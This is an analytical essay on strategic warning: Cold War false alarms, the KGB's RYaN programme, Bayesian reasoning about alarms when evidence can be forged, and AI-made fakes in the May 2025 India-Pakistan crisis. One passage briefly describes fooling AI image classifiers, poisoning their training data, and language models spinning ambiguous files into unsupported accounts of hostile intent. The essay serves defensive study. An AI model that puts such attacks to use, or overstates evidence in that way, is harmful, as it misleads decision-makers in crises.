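# AI, Strategic Warning and the Manipulation of Adversary Perceptions

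## How states watch for attack and read each other's intentions

Strategic warning is notice, days to months ahead, that a rival may be preparing to attack. Governments use satellites, listening posts, agents and analysts to get it. They also try to shape what a rival's analysts conclude about them by hiding real preparations, staging false ones, bluffing, and sometimes sincerely trying to reassure. AI software now helps analysts sort images and intercepted messages, and closely related software can fabricate a general's speech or alter a picture so that an automatic classifier overlooks a missile launcher. A government that wrongly believes an attack is coming may start a war itself. This danger long predates AI, and most of the evidence about it comes from the Cold War.

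### From sensor to decision

Every warning passes through four stages. Collection gathers raw material such as photographs, radio intercepts and agents' reports. Processing makes this material usable for analysts by translating, measuring, filtering and counting. During interpretation, analysts judge what it means. Finally, someone with authority makes a decision, which may be to do nothing.

Suppose a rival's missile brigade leaves its garrison. A satellite photograph shows empty vehicle sheds, a listening station picks up unfamiliar radio traffic, and a villager posts a clip of launchers on a country road. The clip is open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material. Technicians compare the photograph with last week's, count the missing vehicles, and match the road in the clip to a map. They then enter the departure on a list of indicators, which are observable events that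 analysts treat as evidence of preparation for war.

The analyst then has to explain why the brigade moved. It may be on its yearly exercise, or its government may have scattered it for fear of an attack, may want rivals to notice it moving, or may intend to fire. The photograph could look the same in all four cases, so the analyst has to rely on other evidence, such as the season, what the rest of the army is doing and the state of relations. The head of government then has to choose a response based on a short summary of that judgement. A mistake at any step carries through to the later ones, and it usually looks more certain by the end than it did at the start.

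How much time leaders have to respond depends on the kind of warning. Tactical warning, usually from satellites and radar, tells them that an attack has begun or is about to begin, and leaves them only minutes. American missile-warning radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes, and infrared satellites later extended that to between 25 and 30, according to declassified records in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Missiles from a submarine close to the coast could leave far less time. A leader can use those minutes to get bombers off their runways, board an airborne command post, and decide whether to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Strategic warning gives a government time for slower steps, such as calling up reserves, sending submarines to sea, consulting allies, questioning the rival directly, or re-examining the evidence.

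States have differed in how much they rely on detecting launches and how much on earlier signs of conflict. The Soviet Union built satellites and radars that seemed designed for *launch on warning*, which means firing missiles before an incoming strike lands. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, argued that the Soviet military never made this its main plan. Soviet officers expected a "period of tensions" lasting hours to days before any nuclear use, in which they could raise the alert level and make their forces harder to destroy. Gaps in the equipment support this reading. The first radar network did not cover approaches from the north and north-west, and the satellites could not see launches from submarines. These would be odd omissions in a system meant to trigger retaliation within minutes.

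### Signals, indices and the fear of being second

In a standard account of how governments weigh evidence of each other's intentions, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided that evidence into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act meant to convey a message, and a liar can send it as easily as an honest party. An index is evidence that observers trust because it seems tied to real capability or intent and hard to fake. For example, a rival's announcement that its missile brigade is on a yearly exercise is a signal, while whether the vehicles that carry warheads 

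followed the launchers out is an index.

Faking evidence that the target doesn't believe is useless, so a deceiver does best to find out what the target trusts most and fake that. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies wanted Germany to expect an invasion at Calais. German intelligence relied on radio traffic and on agents it believed it controlled, so the Allies used both to invent a largely fictitious army group in south-east England. An index stays reliable only as long as faking it takes more effort than the deception is worth, and faking it can become easier without the observer noticing.

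Such mistakes are most dangerous when they damage *crisis stability*, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that the other is about to. Theorists model the gain by comparing the payoffs of striking first and striking second. The fear depends on what each side believes, so a false warning can create it even if no missiles have moved.

A state's precautions against attack can also be hard for its rival to read. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, uses the example of China's Joint Sword-2024A exercise around Taiwan in May 2024. Taiwan could count the ships and aircraft, but it remained unclear whether they amounted to political messaging, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. A government in that position can raise its readiness with much less confidence than it would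 need to say what the rival intends. The rival then sees forces moving and has to interpret them in turn. The commentary cautions that because AI speeds up detection far more than interpretation, leaders may feel pressed to act visibly before they know what the warning means.

### Why warning fails when the data are good

Richard Betts, another political scientist, spent much of his career studying attacks that succeeded even though the victim had plenty of information. In "Analysis, War, and Decision" (1978) and the book *Surprise Attack* (1982), he argued that the main problem lay in the last two links of the chain.

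Part of his explanation is ambiguity. Signs of real preparations come mixed with exercises, rumours and contradictory reports, and collecting more intelligence brings in more of both. Analysts need preconceptions to interpret this evidence, but preconceptions that have served well for years fail when the rival changes its mind. Leaders may also delay, because mobilisation is expensive and may provoke the attack it is meant to meet, and because a leader who hopes for peace has reasons to wait for one more report.

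The October war of 1973 shows these factors working together. Israel had good information about Egyptian and Syrian forces massing at its borders, but its analysts believed Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft to strike Israeli airfields. Egypt had massed troops for exercises before, and in the spring Israel had partly mobilised, at some cost, for an attack that never came. In October Israel reacted less strongly to the same signs until a few hours before the assault.

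Israel's spring alarm may have been correct. A rival that sees its target mobilise may call off the attack, and then nobody can tell whether the warning was wrong or had prevented the attack. Michael Handel, a historian of intelligence, called this the paradox of the self-negating prophecy. It makes it very hard to learn from experience which indicators to trust.

Betts also described a trade-off that no reform removes. A more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but produces more false alarms, and people who hear many false alarms stop listening. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted the telephone conferences that duty officers held whenever a sensor detected something. In 1979 the officers held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America.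 In the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69. Over those eighteen months only four events led to the next level, a threat assessment conference with senior officers, and none was an attack. Nobody had ever convened the highest-level conference, which brings in the president.

### November 1979: test data on a live screen

One of those four came on 9 November 1979, when displays at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces.

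NORAD was testing software with a simulated Soviet attack when the simulation crossed into the live warning display. The U.S. Space Force describes a planned trial of new warning software on an off-line backup system, with hundreds of artificial launch messages. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) still gave the familiar account that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. Why the messages crossed over remains unclear. After four months of investigation, Hartinger (1980), the NORAD commander, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that NORAD staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

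Officers found the error quickly because they could check the display against satellites and radars. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Carter in a memorandum that survives with a White House cover note in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but within sixty seconds officers outside NORAD noticed that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars had detected nothing either. A conference judged the threat false in less than six minutes according to Brown, or eight according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him.

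The designers meant the system to work this way. As Hart and Goldwater explained, the satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor while the radars track a solid object, so one natural accident is unlikely to fool both. The test data had corrupted the processing of warning data but not its collection. An error or an enemy that also affected the sensors would have removed the comparison that settled the matter.

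Accounts disagree about how far the alarm spread. Kimball (2019), writing for an arms-control organisation, says American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown had an interest in defending the system, but he was reporting in secret to the president within two weeks of the event, so his version probably deserves more weight. The best-known anecdote may be about a different night. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning about 2,200 incoming missiles and learned it was a false alarm just before he would have rung the president. The National Security Archive placed the call in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and was caused by a faulty chip that wrote the digit 2 over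 zeros in NORAD's outgoing messages, the kind of fault that would produce a figure like 2,200.

American officials drew opposite lessons. Brown found the episode largely reassuring because people had overridden the machine. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and complained of complacency. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, sent Carter a private message that called the error "fraught with a tremendous danger". Scott Sagan, a political scientist who later studied the records, countered that the outcome was partly luck. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that day, or if relations had been worse, officers seeing the same display might have been more nervous. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but was turned down for lack of money. Afterwards the Air Force paid $16 million for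 a separate test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow. A satellite had signalled a missile launch from the United States, and it soon signalled four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to say whether the warning was valid.

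The false report came from the sensor itself. Forden and colleagues reconstructed the geometry and infer that sunlight reflected from clouds caused it. Soviet early-warning satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana could line up, and high clouds could then reflect concentrated sunlight into the detector. The Soviet Union afterwards kept a satellite in a different orbit to provide a second view of the same fields, which is consistent with this explanation.

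Petrov judged the alarm false because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles, he did not fully trust a system that had only just entered service, and, as RFE/RL recounts, ground radars failed to confirm the launches. The radars were the same kind of check as in 1979, but the argument about five missiles was a preconception about what an American attack would look like. It was right that night, but it would have misled him if the attack had been real and small, or if a forger had known to simulate five hundred missiles.

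Petrov's role in preventing a nuclear war may have been smaller than popular accounts suggest. *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, published in The Conversation, credits him with averting a panicked retaliation by not informing his superiors. But Forden and colleagues note that, by Petrov's own later account, the General Staff seems to have been calling him for information, so the alert may have reached it automatically. Podvig's view of Soviet doctrine further weakens the popular version, because commanders who expected a massive attack after a period of tension had little reason to retaliate against five unconfirmed missile detections. Podvig's articles are hard to reconcile on a related question. In 2000 he warned that the decay of Russia's warning system made accidental war more likely, but in 2003 he argued that it did not, since Russian commanders knew the system was failing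 and could disregard it. Petrov's judgement was good and probably spared his superiors some alarm, but whether it prevented a war is unknown because they never had to decide whether to retaliate.

### RYaN and the war scare

The 1979 and 1983 alarms concerned tactical warning and lasted minutes. The KGB's Project RYaN, whose name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was an attempt at strategic warning that ran for most of a decade. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* describes it as the largest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history, launched in 1981 to anticipate a surprise nuclear strike by combining computer technology with agents' reports.

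The Soviet Union began with a computer program meant to measure the risk of an American first strike empirically, using military, political and economic indicators. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the program to 1979 and draws on a 1990 study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel reporting to the White House. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board as saying that the model used "over 40,000 weighted elements". The board judged that the Soviets depended heavily on the model during the war scare.

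A model of that kind needs a steady supply of observations, and the KGB assigned hundreds of officers to collect them. Its 1984 catalogue, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack*, survived in the files of the Stasi, the East German security service. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* counts 292 indicators in the catalogue. Many concern activity around official buildings in Washington, including the White House parking lot. Full car parks late at night are consistent with preparations for a nuclear strike, but also with officials working late on a budget dispute.

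The reporting rules made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described them with the historian Christopher Andrew. Stations had to file at fixed intervals, in effect filling a quota, and to pass on alarming observations even if their officers did not believe them. They reported lit ministry windows and blood-donor drives to Moscow as possible signs of war. Headquarters took the growing file as confirmation and asked for more. Many stations appeared to agree because they were all answering the same questionnaire. The officers at NORAD had been able to check satellites and radars that were independent of the faulty display, but analysts in Moscow had no comparable source within RYaN. The reports could mislead them even if no one was trying to deceive them.

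In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union flew extra reconnaissance missions and raised the readiness of air units in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, an American general in charge of air intelligence in Europe, learned of the Soviet alert and chose not to respond with one of his own. The Conversation credits him, like Petrov, with possibly preventing a nuclear war.

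The advisory board thought the Soviet fear was real and the danger serious, especially because Brezhnev had died in 1982 and his successor, Yuri Andropov, was dying, which left authority over nuclear weapons uncertain. American intelligence agencies, however, had concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, despite their elaborate reaction to the exercise. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the scare is largely a myth and that RYaN was barely working in 1983. The documents are consistent with his view, since the KGB's catalogue dates from a year after Able Archer and the Stasi files on RYaN are most informative about the years from 1984 onward. Soviet commanders did take real precautions, and some Soviet officials were plainly frightened. But establishing that there was a near miss would require a record of Soviet leaders considering a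 strike in November 1983, and historians have not produced one. RYaN is better evidence of how a warning system can misinterpret information, because it was large, well funded and built around a computer model, yet it identified ordinary Western office life as signs of attack.

### Where AI enters the chain

At the collection stage, AI-generated footage and doctored satellite images can show movements that never happened, while decoys and camouflage designed to defeat automated surveillance can hide real ones. An adversary can attack processing by feeding crafted inputs to the models that identify vehicles or translate messages, or by planting false material in their training data. Interpretation can go wrong without any enemy action, when a language model turns an ambiguous file into a fluent account of hostile intent that the evidence does not support. At the point of decision, faster alerts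 and confidently worded recommendations can leave a leader with less time and less inclination to ask whether a missile brigade is moving for its yearly exercise.

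## How much an alarm proves when evidence can be faked

An alarm that would have sounded anyway proves nothing. Its value depends on how much more probable it is when an attack is coming than when none is, and statisticians call that ratio the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines the ratio with what the analyst believed beforehand:

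posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds of an attack before the alarm, and posterior odds are the odds after it. A probability of 1 in 100 is the same as odds of 1 to 99.

### One sensor in peace and in crisis

Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet days. Its likelihood ratio is 99 divided by 0.1, or 990. If the chance of attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 10,000, an alarm raises the odds of attack from 1:9,999 to 990:9,999, which is a probability of only about 9%. A million such days would include 100 attacks and 999,900 quiet days. The sensor would catch 99 of the attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in eleven would be real.

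In a crisis, the chance of an attack before any alarm might be 1 in 100. The same alarm from the same sensor then gives odds of 990 to 99, or 10 to 1, and the probability of attack is about 91%. The interpretation of tactical warning therefore depends heavily on strategic warning. *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) says that in American procedure, intelligence about the political situation acts somewhat like a Bayesian prior for the satellite and radar data.

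The example's false-alarm rate of one day in 1,000 is, if anything, too low. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) counted six false alarms at NORAD in the three years from 1978 to 1980, or about one day in 180.

### What a forger changes

Suppose someone finds a way to trigger the sensor, and false alarms rise to 1% of quiet days. The likelihood ratio drops to 99, so an alarm in the crisis now means a 50% chance of attack. A receiver who doesn't know about the forger still multiplies the odds of attack by 990 and believes the chance is 91%. On an ordinary day, a forged alarm would raise the receiver's estimate to only 9%, so a forger who wants to cause panic does best to wait for a crisis.

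A receiver can also be too suspicious. Suppose a receiver thinks forgers would set off the alarm on 10% of quiet days, when in fact nobody is tampering with it. The receiver uses a likelihood ratio of 9.9 and reads a crisis alarm as a 9% chance of attack, when the correct figure is 91%. An attacker can cause this mistake on purpose. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, a study of how deception exploits ordinary habits of thought, pointed out that it is hard to persuade watch officers that nothing is happening, because they spend their days looking for an attack. He suggested that a deceiver might instead provoke several alerts with no attack behind them, so that the officers take the real one less seriously.

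The right amount of suspicion is usually somewhere between none and total, and people are bad at keeping it there. Heuer reported that they tend to sort evidence into reliable and unreliable, and then treat a report that is 80% likely to be accurate as though it were certain. If the receiver thinks there is an 80% chance that the sensor is clean and a 20% chance that the forger is at work, the blended false-alarm rate is 0.28%, and an alarm during a crisis has about a 78% chance of being real. That chance would be 91% if the receiver assumed the sensor was clean, and 50% if the receiver assumed the forger was at work.

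Deception is also an appealing explanation for anything puzzling, because it is orderly, fits a low opinion of the enemy, and can be made to agree with almost any fact. Heuer thought this problem had plagued the CIA's long argument over whether the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko was genuine.

Exposing a fake may not undo its effect either. If officers learn that a forger would have set off the alarm whether or not an attack was coming, their estimate should go back to 1 in 100. Heuer cited an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received made-up scores. They still believed they were good or bad at the task after the experimenters explained that the scores were meaningless. It is uncertain whether a general staff would behave like those volunteers. Heuer acknowledged that generalising from laboratory experiments is a problem, but he had informally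 repeated several such experiments with intelligence analysts and got the same results.

### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a radar with the same error rates watches for the same attack, and its errors are independent of the satellite's. The likelihood ratios then multiply, so two alarms together have a ratio of 990 × 990, or 980,100. Even on an ordinary day, that means a 99% chance of attack. If the radar stays silent, the odds of attack fall by a factor of about 100, because it misses only 1% of attacks but stays quiet on 99.9% of peaceful days. This is why the lack of radar confirmation counted for so much in 1983.

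| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack, ordinary day | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm only | 990 | 9% | 91% |
| Satellite alarm, radar silent | 9.9 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Satellite and radar alarms, errors independent | 980,100 | 99% | 99.99% |
| Satellite alarm only, forger at work | 99 | 1% | 50% |
| Satellite alarm, forger at work on it, radar silent | 0.99 | 0.01% | 1% |
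| Both alarms, forger able to trigger both at once | 109 | 1% | 52% |

The last row shows the worst case, in which a single forgery reaches both sensors. The second alarm then raises the probability of a crisis only from 50% to 52%, because the radar also goes off on nearly every quiet day when the forger fools the satellite. An analyst who multiplies the likelihood ratios as if the sensors were independent will put the probability at 99.99%. A second report that only repeats the first has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it adds nothing. A satellite picture, a newspaper story and an ally's assessment that all go back to one doctored image are one piece of evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, treat dependent sources as one source in their mathematical model of warning. That works only if the analyst knows where each report came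 from, and they concede that an unidentified source may defeat the method. Heuer noted the old maxim that deceivers should control as many channels as they can, since people trust a little consistent evidence more than a larger body with some contradictions in it.

Warning systems seek independent evidence through *dual phenomenology*, the practice of confirming a launch with two physically different kinds of sensor, normally the infrared satellites and radars that officers compared in 1979. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, a study of the US military's 2011 rules for missile warning, found that this practice is built into how the system measures coverage. For warning of regional attacks, the rules also call for "stereo" coverage, meaning that two satellites must be able to see the same area from different angles. This is a weaker check because both satellites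 measure heat and send data to the same ground system. It still helps with natural accidents, since a reflection off a cloud is unlikely to look like a missile from two directions (Arms Control Wonk, 2008). Even radar doesn't help if someone alters the data after the radar and satellite streams have merged.

Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, described an American rule that departed from this arithmetic. By his account, which Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, strategic intelligence already supplied one indication, so a single sensor was enough. In the worked example, the crisis multiplies the odds of attack by about 100 and a radar confirmation multiplies them by 990, so the rule let much weaker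 evidence replace strong evidence. Strategic intelligence also rests partly on agents, intercepts and public footage, which a deceiver can manipulate without tampering with a satellite. Because it feared sabotage, NORAD would even count an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, so an enemy or a burnt-out component could have supplied the missing confirmation without any false missile signal.

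### When to act

A probability doesn't settle what to do. Let *p* be the chance of attack, *F* the cost of responding when there is no attack, and *M* the cost of failing to respond when there is one. Suppose for simplicity that the correct choice costs nothing. Responding then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Responding is cheaper once *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *F*, which happens when *p* rises above

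p* = F / (F + M)

Each response has its own threshold, the probability of attack above which it is justified. Getting bombers off the ground uses fuel and causes some alarm abroad, while leaving them to be destroyed might be 99 times worse. The threshold is then 1%, so an alarm on an ordinary day, which implies a 9% chance of attack, easily justifies it. Launching missiles by mistake starts a nuclear war. If a leader counts that as nine times worse than failing to launch under a real attack, the threshold is 90%. A leader deceived into believing the probability is 91% would launch, but would hold back if they knew the true figure was 50%.

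*M* should include only what the response would have saved. Launching doesn't stop the warheads already on their way, so a country with missile submarines safely at sea would mainly lose its land-based missiles by not launching. This raises the threshold. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the analyst can also wait for the next signal, and should do so as long as the response can still be carried out afterwards. Waiting is often the best option when there are days to decide, but it may not be possible when there are only minutes.

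The American rules follow the same logic. Hayes found that for short-range missiles aimed at forces in a region, commanders chose "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports, because troops who take shelter for nothing lose little. Warning of an attack on North America has to meet a much stricter standard. But the two systems share satellites and some ground equipment, and Hayes worries that a regional error could now quickly reach the top of the chain of command. During a crisis, site commanders in the regional system may also drop the requirement that an operator take two separate actions before releasing a report, a check meant to prevent inadvertent releases.

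Betts's trade-off between misses and false alarms comes from setting the threshold for an alarm. An infrared detector picks up missiles, sunlit clouds and much else, so someone has to decide how bright and how missile-like a reading must be to count. A looser standard catches fainter launches but mistakes more clouds for missiles. Suppose it raises detection from 99% to 99.9% and false alarms from 0.1% to 1%. The system then misses a tenth as many attacks, but an alarm in a crisis means only a 50% chance of attack, as it did with the forger at work. The American instruction calls the relationship "adjustable" and adds that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". A better sensor, or a second independent one, can improve both rates at once.

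### Camouflage, silence and Geist's Bayesian appendix

So far the deceiver has only added false alarms, but hiding an attack changes the same likelihood ratio. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Geist 2025), a book on AI and nuclear war first published in 2023, devotes an appendix to "A Bayesian Perspective on Camouflage, Concealment, and Deception". These belong together because, as the worked example shows, they all move the ratio toward 1, where an alarm no longer changes the estimated probability of an attack. Camouflage and concealment do this by lowering the chance of detection when an attack is coming, while decoys and forgeries raise the chance of an alarm when it isn't.

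Hiding attacks mainly makes the absence of an alarm less reassuring. With the original sensor, a day without an alarm during a crisis lowers the estimated chance of attack from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. If camouflage hides half of all attacks, the same quiet day lowers it only to 1 in 200. A government that hasn't noticed the camouflage will therefore underestimate the chance of attack by a factor of about fifty.

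Silence can be evidence of an attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied their model to the days before Pearl Harbor. American listeners last attributed a radio signal to the Japanese carrier force on 26 November 1941, and from the next morning they heard nothing. Several intelligence reports recorded this as no indication of fleet movement. But American officers had warned in March that a fast raiding force might reach Hawaii without notice, and analysts expected plenty of radio traffic from ships in Japan's Pacific island territories. Silence was therefore more probable if the carriers were on their way to Hawaii than if they were at some of the other locations in the model. The model shows that hearing nothing has a likelihood ratio like any other observation. It doesn't show that a 1941 analyst would have identified Pearl Harbor as the target, because Blum and Paté-Cornell chose the probabilities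 knowing the outcome.

Geist's wider argument, that AI may favour the side that hides, depends on the receiver not knowing these rates. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) explains that anyone using unreliable data needs a theory, drawn from outside the data, of which data to discount. In the worked example, however many alarms the receiver gets, it cannot tell whether the false-alarm rate is 0.1% or 1% without finding out which alarms were false. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review, describes Geist's idea of "engineered multistability", in which a state makes each sensor reading fit several contradictory explanations. A reading that fits attack and no attack equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the receiver's prior probability of attack unchanged.

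### Guessed priors and adaptive opponents

The prior is the least well-supported number in the calculation. *What Are the Odds* (2013), which tries to estimate the probability of nuclear war, starts from the problem that direct data are scarce because nuclear-armed states have never fought one. Changing the crisis prior in the example from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the probability of an attack, given an alarm, from 91% to 50%, the same drop the forger caused. Changing it to 1 in 10 raises that probability to 99%. No record of past crises can show which prior is right. When Barrett and colleagues needed the chance that leaders would launch on a serious false warning during a US-Russian crisis, they found no historical case to use, so they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* calls such figures "fuzzy" and raises the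 question of how much the fuzziness should affect a prudent decision. At a minimum, a leader should check whether a tenfold change in the prior would change the recommended action.

The likelihood ratio is also unreliable when an opponent can choose it. Engineers can measure how often clouds fool a satellite because clouds don't change in response to the satellite. A forger can leave the system alone for years while it builds up an excellent record, then act when the prior is high and leaders are close to a threshold. The receiver can adapt too, which sometimes undoes the deceiver's gain. Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019) modelled a weak state that may be building a nuclear bomb and a strong state that relies on a noisy intelligence signal to decide whether to attack. The weak state can disrupt the signal, and both sides know how good its equipment for doing so is. In the model, better equipment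 left the weak state worse off and made it more likely to let inspectors in.

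## Faked statements, footage and satellite images in recent crises

In the worked example, the forger set off a warning sensor directly. There is no public record of anyone doing that with AI in a real crisis. The fakes of recent years appeared on social media and television instead, so they could influence a decision about war only if they reached someone with the authority to make it, or someone that person listens to.

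### How a fake gets to someone who can act on it

The most indirect way a fake can lead to escalation is through public pressure. People watch a clip that seems to show an atrocity or a great victory and demand revenge or a second blow, which makes it politically harder for a leader who was ready to stop to do so. This works even on a leader who knows the clip is false. The leader's estimate of the chance of attack doesn't change, but waiting becomes more politically damaging, so the leader is willing to act on a lower estimate than before.

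Fakes reach decision-makers more directly through news media, because ministers and their staff watch television during a crisis. When a broadcaster airs a clip from an anonymous account, the broadcaster's name makes it look like reporting. Once several channels have copied the clip, it looks like several separate reports, although it is still one piece of evidence.

Open-source analysts, who work out where and when public pictures were taken, now supply journalists and some governments with evidence that once came only from spy satellites. An analyst who is fooled by a fake passes it on with map coordinates and a confident caption. A forger can also pose as an analyst and publish the fake directly.

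Intelligence staff read this material too. They could add a clip of missile launchers on a country road to their list of indicators whether a villager filmed it or a model generated it. Rich states can check the clip against their own satellite pictures and intercepts, but poorer ones may have little to check it against. Fakes that deceive intelligence staff bear most directly on strategic warning, and outsiders know least about them because an agency that fell for one has little reason to announce it. The absence of a known case is therefore weaker evidence that no agency has been fooled than it may seem.

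Governments have acted on faked statements made without AI. In November 2008, during the attack on Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, reached Pakistan's president and threatened war. Zaffar Abbas reported in Dawn (*A hoax call that could have triggered war*, 2008) that Pakistan put its forces on high alert for about a day. Mukherjee denied making the call. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, took a fake article seriously. In it, an Israeli politician threatened Pakistan with nuclear destruction, and Asif replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too.

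Asif's mistake led only to an embarrassing tweet, but the 2008 call changed the readiness of a nuclear-armed state's forces. The caller needed only a plausible voice and a phone line to the president that bypassed analysts. Voice cloning would make such a call easier to fake today, which is one more reason for governments to keep authenticated hotlines.

### Faked words and faked damage

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or imagery that passes for a real recording. It can imitate either of Jervis's kinds of evidence. A leader's cloned voice announcing mobilisation is a faked signal, while a fake picture of a burning airbase or of launchers parked in a wood is a faked index.

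The person impersonated in a fake is well placed to rebut it. In March 2022 a deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms appeared on a hacked television station's website. Zelensky posted a video rebuttal the same day, and no Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered in response to the fake. It helped that the fake was crude. But his denial was also just a video, so it could convince only people who trusted the channel it came through, and he had to be alive, well and able to record a message.

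Nobody can deny a faked index in that way, so someone has to inspect the place it shows. A government can send an officer to its own port in minutes, but not to a rival's garrison. A false picture of damage therefore seldom fools the government that supposedly suffered it, though it may mislead the other side's public. Governments find it much harder to rule out a false picture of events inside a rival's territory, which are the events that strategic warning is about.

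### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of being behind the attack. Pakistan denied it and called the attack a "false flag" that India had staged as a pretext. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), a study for the British think tank BASIC, uses public sources and interviews with 30 experts and former officials in both countries to reconstruct what followed.

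For two weeks India and Pakistan took mostly diplomatic measures, with some shelling along the line that divides Kashmir. India suspended the treaty that divides the rivers of the Indus basin, which had stayed in force through every earlier crisis, and Pakistan closed its airspace and stopped trade. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 7 May, India fired missiles at nine sites that it described as terrorist camps. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets.

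India says Pakistan attacked Indian military installations with drones and missiles overnight into 8 May. According to Pakistani accounts, Pakistan was exercising restraint and did not attack any Indian positions that day. India struck Pakistani air defence radars on the morning of 8 May.

On the evening of 9 May, after American intelligence suggested that India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile, Vice President JD Vance called Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of "dramatic escalation". A few hours later India struck 11 Pakistani airbases. One of them, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters of the National Command Authority, which controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan hit Indian bases in return. The two armies' directors of military operations then used their hotline to agree a ceasefire that took effect at 5pm Indian time on 10 May.

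Falsehoods circulated throughout the crisis. Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, collected 1,200 posts for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington. The most relevant fake here is an entirely AI-generated video in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the spokesman of Pakistan's armed forces, appears to admit the loss of two JF-17 fighters. An Indian journalist, a Hindu nationalist influencer and the channel Sudarshan News were among those who shared it.

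Faking an admission was shrewd. People discount a military spokesman's boasts because he would boast in any case, but they give far more weight to an admitted loss because a liar on his side would have no reason to invent one. Viewers would therefore treat this signal almost as an index. The supposed loss of two aircraft was also small enough to be believable.

Most of the other material was far less sophisticated. Khan and colleagues found that both sides used recycled pictures more than any other technique, including AI. Footage of Israeli strikes on Gaza was presented as Indian strikes on Pakistan, a plane crash in Philadelphia as the destruction of Karachi port, and a tanker explosion in Dubai as a hit on an Indian base. Clips from combat video games were also widely viewed. One that supposedly showed Pakistani jets falling over the Indian town of Bhuj drew 2.2 million views.

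| False claim | Material behind it | Who could check it at once |
|---|---|---|
| India's navy has attacked Karachi port | Photograph of a 2023 naval drill | Both governments |
| Rawalpindi's stadium lies in ruins | AI-generated image, 9.6 million views | Pakistan |
| Pakistan's spokesman admits losing two jets | AI-generated video | Pakistan |
| Pakistan has captured an Indian woman pilot | AI-generated images and video | India |
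| Indian troops have raised a white flag at Chumar | Near-identical text posts | India |
| Pakistan's army chief is under arrest after a coup | Doctored news tickers and clips | Pakistan |
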